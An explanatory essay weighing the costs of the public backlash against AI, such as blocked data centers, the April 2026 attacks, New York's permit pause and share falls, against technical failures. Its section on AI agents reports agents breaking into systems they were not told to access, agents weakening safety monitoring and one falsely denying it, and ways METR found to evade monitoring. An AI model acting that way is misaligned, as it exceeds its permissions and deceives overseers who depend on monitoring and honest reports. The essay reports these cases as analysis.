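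Yam's experience suggests that technologists aren't the only ones who misjudge public opinion on AI. She studies public opinion for a living, and she had seen so many headlines about AI that she thought people might be tired of the subject. But only 21% said that others were making too much of AI, while 36% said too little.

A survey led by University College London, published in 2025, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about the technology's risks and benefits and about the public's role in it. Their answers can show whether they respect the public or want to involve it, but not how accurately they predict public opinion, since a researcher who wants to consult people may still be surprised by what they say.

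Geoffrey Miller asked his 124,000 Twitter followers to estimate the chance of a strong, organized backlash against AI within 20 years. Of the 1,106 people who gave an estimate, about 69% put it above 20%, far more than he had expected. Only about 1% of his followers voted, and they weren't a sample of technologists. By his account, most of his followers were male, college-educated, and centrist, conservative, libertarian or slightly left-wing. The 20% threshold was also low, since someone who gives a backlash a 25% chance thinks it probably won't happen. The poll didn't define "strong", so nobody could say for certain which voters were right.

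In August 2026, Gavin Baker predicted that a more cheerful message about AI would win people over, and Amodei doubted it. The Searchlight Institute's test supports Amodei, at least for brief messages. But both men are technologists, Baker as an investor and Amodei as a developer, so the result doesn't show that technologists as a group misjudge the public.

### A study that could settle it

None of these surveys compares technologists' predictions of public opinion with the public's actual answers. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply. They would show investors, safety researchers, academics, and executives and engineers at AI companies the exact wording of perhaps 20 questions that a polling firm was about to put to a representative sample. Each participant would predict the percentage choosing each answer, with a prize for accuracy. Participants would also answer the questions themselves,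 so that researchers could check whether people who like AI overestimate how many others do.

The study would need ordinary people as a comparison group, because most people are poor at estimating public opinion. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber found that Americans thought only 37–43% of the public supported major climate policies, when actual support was 66–80%. Suppose technologists guess that 35% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, when the true figure is 52%. If ordinary people guess 38%, they are wrong by 14 points, so only three points of the technologists' 17-point error are specific to them. Congressional staff would make another useful comparison group, since understanding voters is part of their job.

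Technologists' predictions should also have to beat a simple rule, such as repeating last year's result. On Pew's main question, that rule would have been right to within two points in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It would have been far less accurate for adults under 30, whose concern grew by eight points in each of the last two years. New questions, or questions about particular groups, would therefore reveal more than questions whose answers participants could look up.

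Predicting a poll is easier than predicting what people will do, so the researchers should also ask for forecasts of protests, votes and cancelled subscriptions. To test Herd's belief that opinion could change within weeks, they would have to interview the same people before and after a major event. This is feasible, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center reinterviewed 93% of its spring 2026 respondents that summer.

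The researchers should also report each group's errors separately, including their direction. An executive might expect people to accept mass unemployment quietly, while a safety researcher might expect a warning to cause havoc. If the public does neither, both are wrong, but their errors would cancel out in an average.

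## What the backlash has done so far, beside AI failures

Some people who tell pollsters they dislike AI have also acted on that dislike. Since early 2025, opponents have blocked data centers, lobbied for new laws and voted, and in April 2026 there were two attacks on people's homes. Over the same period, AI systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to access. These events allow a first, rough comparison of the harm from public reaction and from technical failure.

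### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6, somebody fired 13 rounds at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a handwritten note reading "No Data Centers". WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026) reports that the gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son but hurt neither. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a data center that Gibson supported in his district. The report names no suspect, so the note is the only evidence of a motive. The neighborhood group fighting the project condemned the shooting. Gibson told reporters that evening that he still backed the data center, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

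Four days later, a man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, two decades after de Garis predicted that assassins would target the heads of AI companies. The fire burned an outside gate and injured nobody. Federal prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of traveling to the city to kill Altman. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), the complaint alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which urged people to kill AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that state prosecutors charged him with trying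 to kill Altman and a security guard. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to court documents, the accused man had written about "our impending extinction" (Fortune, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026), so fear of AI probably explains the choice of target, but it may not explain the violence. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

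On April 12 a car stopped near Altman's house and someone in it apparently fired a gun. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman, Fox News (2026) reported. Unless new evidence appears, it doesn't belong in a count of anti-AI violence, though some accounts include it as a third attack. Sun's essay on jasmi.news, published on April 13, treats it as a second attempt on Altman.

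That leaves two attacks, in a country where roughly 140 million adults are more concerned than excited about AI by Pew's measure. They came closer to killing people than the lack of injuries suggests. Gibson said the bullets struck a few steps from the table where his son had been playing the day before. A single assassination could lead companies to hide their work or governments to restrict protest.

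### Refused and delayed data centers

Most opposition to data centers is peaceful and local. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The research firm's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* gives at least $156 billion for all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active opposition groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833.

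These sums are the value of the projects, which is much larger than the loss. A developer who has to wait a year keeps the money until construction starts, and one who loses a site can look for another. If projects worth half of the $130 billion were delayed a year and lost a 10% return, and developers built the other half elsewhere at 10% extra cost, the loss would be $13 billion, a tenth of the total. These percentages are invented, but Data Center Watch adds blocked and delayed projects together, so better ones can't be calculated from its total. Some projects delayed in 2025 may appear again in the 2026 count.

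The test for overreaction also requires subtracting whatever the neighbors gained. A resident quoted by Fortune complained that a utility's customers would pay for the improvements a data center needed. If she was right, stopping the project saved those customers money. Some of this opposition also has little to do with AI. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* lists noise, air pollution and strain on power and water supplies among the objections, and people might object to a large factory for the same reasons.

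New York went further than any other state. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The order lasts until another agency has studied how such data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers used mainly for purposes such as medical care and education. The legislature had passed a stricter bill, with a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

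New York's order pausing data center permits is not a blanket moratorium, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), although newspapers called it a ban on construction. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, reported the order under a headline that mocked it because the state has so few data centers.

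Estimates of what the order stopped vary widely. The title of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives $10 billion. But data centers with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Those would cost about $120 billion at $10 billion a gigawatt, which is a low price for a data center full of AI chips. Most of these connection requests were probably far from construction, since developers often apply in several places and build in one.

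None of these figures measures how much capacity moved to another state or country. Sun's friends in the industry think most of it moves. Researchers could check by following each refused project for a year or two to see whether its developer applied for a similar one elsewhere. Some refusals may not last, because developers have started to sue over them and, TechRadar reports, have already had some victories.

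Unlike the older cases of hasty policy, the New York order includes a program for learning more while it is in force. By the end of 2026, state officials must hold a technical conference on connecting large users to the grid, and they must publish proposals by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The pause has no end date, though, so it could continue simply because the study is late. Legislators around the country have filed more than 300 bills on data centers, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State*, so other states may follow, although most bills never become law.

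### The midterms and Congress

In the congressional elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale). Democrats won both houses by wide margins and will take control in January 2027.

AI doesn't seem to have caused that result. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the news site Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, which fits the doubts about salience. Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did badly while groups favoring safety rules did well. This is only modest evidence that voters punished the industry, because when one party wins by a wide margin, a group's record depends heavily on how many of that party's candidates it supported.

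Transformer compared the main bills in early December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
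| The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others and allows limits on how fast AI's abilities grow |

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the ban on superintelligence that Sanders had promised in September. The bill would pause advanced AI development as well, which makes it the closest proposal in Congress to the permanent freeze that Bostrom worries about.

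None of these is law. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January. A bill that passes would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. According to Transformer, the election made strong legislation much more likely. So far, though, people who fear bad federal AI laws can point only to proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months even if it passed.

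### The share falls of November

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, two days after the election. That left it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

Reuters named three worries behind the fall on November 5: how companies would finance their AI spending, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centers. Only the third is about the backlash, and nobody can say what share of the losses it caused. An investor who doubted that data centers would earn back their cost would have had a reason to sell whatever the public thought of AI.

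A fall in share prices is also a different sort of harm from a hospital going without a useful tool. The companies own the same buildings and employ the same people as the day before. The fall becomes a real cost if companies can't raise money for projects worth building, or if households spend less because their savings have shrunk. If the industry was building too much, lower prices may even prevent waste. According to Xinhua, the index was still close to its November 5 level on December 4, so the fall had neither reversed nor turned into a long collapse.

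### What AI agents have done

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Fortune reported that most dated from May or June. The worst known cases were break-ins, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. According to the magazine Information Age, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may have mattered as much as the breach, because until then nobody could check what the agent had accessed or warn the people affected.

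In October OpenAI described two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless persistence at a task, but had no satisfying explanation. Neither case did any reported harm outside the company, but both are worrying because companies rely on such monitoring to find other failures.

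The true count is probably higher than nineteen. The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer and found several ways an agent could have avoided it. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, but it has since started doing so for its most capable models. Companies also choose whether to publish cases, so one that discloses nothing can look safer than OpenAI. The problem isn't limited to one developer, since a Meta model hacked another company in the summer.

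No public report links these agents to a death, but some families blame chatbots for the death of a relative. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have brought similar cases. OpenAI denies responsibility, and it is hard to prove what caused any one suicide. If the families are right, these deaths count as technical failures, because the system harmed its users in a way its makers did not intend.

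### The two records compared

| | Reaction to AI | Technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | None in the two attacks | None reported from agents; lawsuits blame chatbots for several suicides |
| **Money** | $286 billion of data centers blocked or delayed through March 2026, with a much smaller actual loss; an unknown part of the share falls | No published total |
| **Delay** | About a year for large new sites in New York; unknown elsewhere | None measured |
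| **Can people undo it?** | Mostly, since developers can sue, reapply or build elsewhere | Partly, since engineers can repair a system but nobody can recall copied data or restore a life |

Public backlash has clearly cost more money than AI failures so far, but the comparison is skewed toward that result because the costs of backlash are easier to see. Data centers have published prices and public hearings, so outsiders can estimate what is lost when opposition blocks one. When an AI agent switches off a monitoring system, there is no published price for the harm, and outsiders learn about it only when the company tells them.

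The columns also overlap, because people react to failures. Information Age reported that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI after the Medicare breach. If the new rules do no more harm than they prevent, it seems fair to count that harm under the failure that prompted them. Any excess would belong in the backlash column. Calculating that excess, again, requires an estimate of the technical risk.

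Small harms so far are weak evidence about the chance of rare, very large ones, whether from AI failures or from the backlash. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and another puts it at 0.01%. The first would have given a 90% chance that 2025 and 2026 would pass without one, and the second 99.98%, so neither should be surprised that none happened. Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible beforehand should now favor the second by only about 53 to 47. The same arithmetic applies to a war over AI.

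Near misses are more informative than years without incidents. An AI agent that attacks targets nobody chose shows that one step toward a loss of control can happen in practice, and a document listing executives' addresses shows the same for political violence. But neither shows how often the remaining steps would follow.

### Has the backlash slowed AI?

Progress sped up during the months when the opposition was growing fastest. In November METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. In a second analysis, METR used OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of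 how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Even so, progress might have been faster without the backlash. Data centers also take a year or more to build, so a site that a town refused in February 2026 would not have been used to train models by November. Any slowdown from lost sites should appear in 2027 or later.

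The delay may still be small. Suppose opposition left developers with 10% less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Better training methods would make up the difference in about five weeks at the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites (3-fold a year), and in about nine days at the fastest (60-fold). The delay would be longer if the shortage kept growing, or if it also slowed the search for better methods.

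The clearest deliberate delay came from a company, Anthropic. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the purpose was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, neither protesters nor the Medicare breach caused it. The delay may also have little effect on the pace of AI, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pause in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

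### Has it brought safeguards?

Several safeguards appeared after the September warnings. On September 29 companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. On December 3 the White House announced that six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Public alarm may have contributed, but the commitments also followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which would have given officials a reason to act even if voters had been calm.

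In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. In September, Amodei had attributed Anthropic's decision to the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. Companies may also have unstated motives, such as avoiding stricter laws, but there is no good evidence that public pressure was decisive.

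The evidence that the public influenced policy is stronger in New York, where legislators had passed a tougher bill, backed by more than 60 memos of support, before Hochul signed her order. The resulting study may well lead to fairer electricity prices or limits on water use, but it will not examine whether the models running in the data centers are safe.
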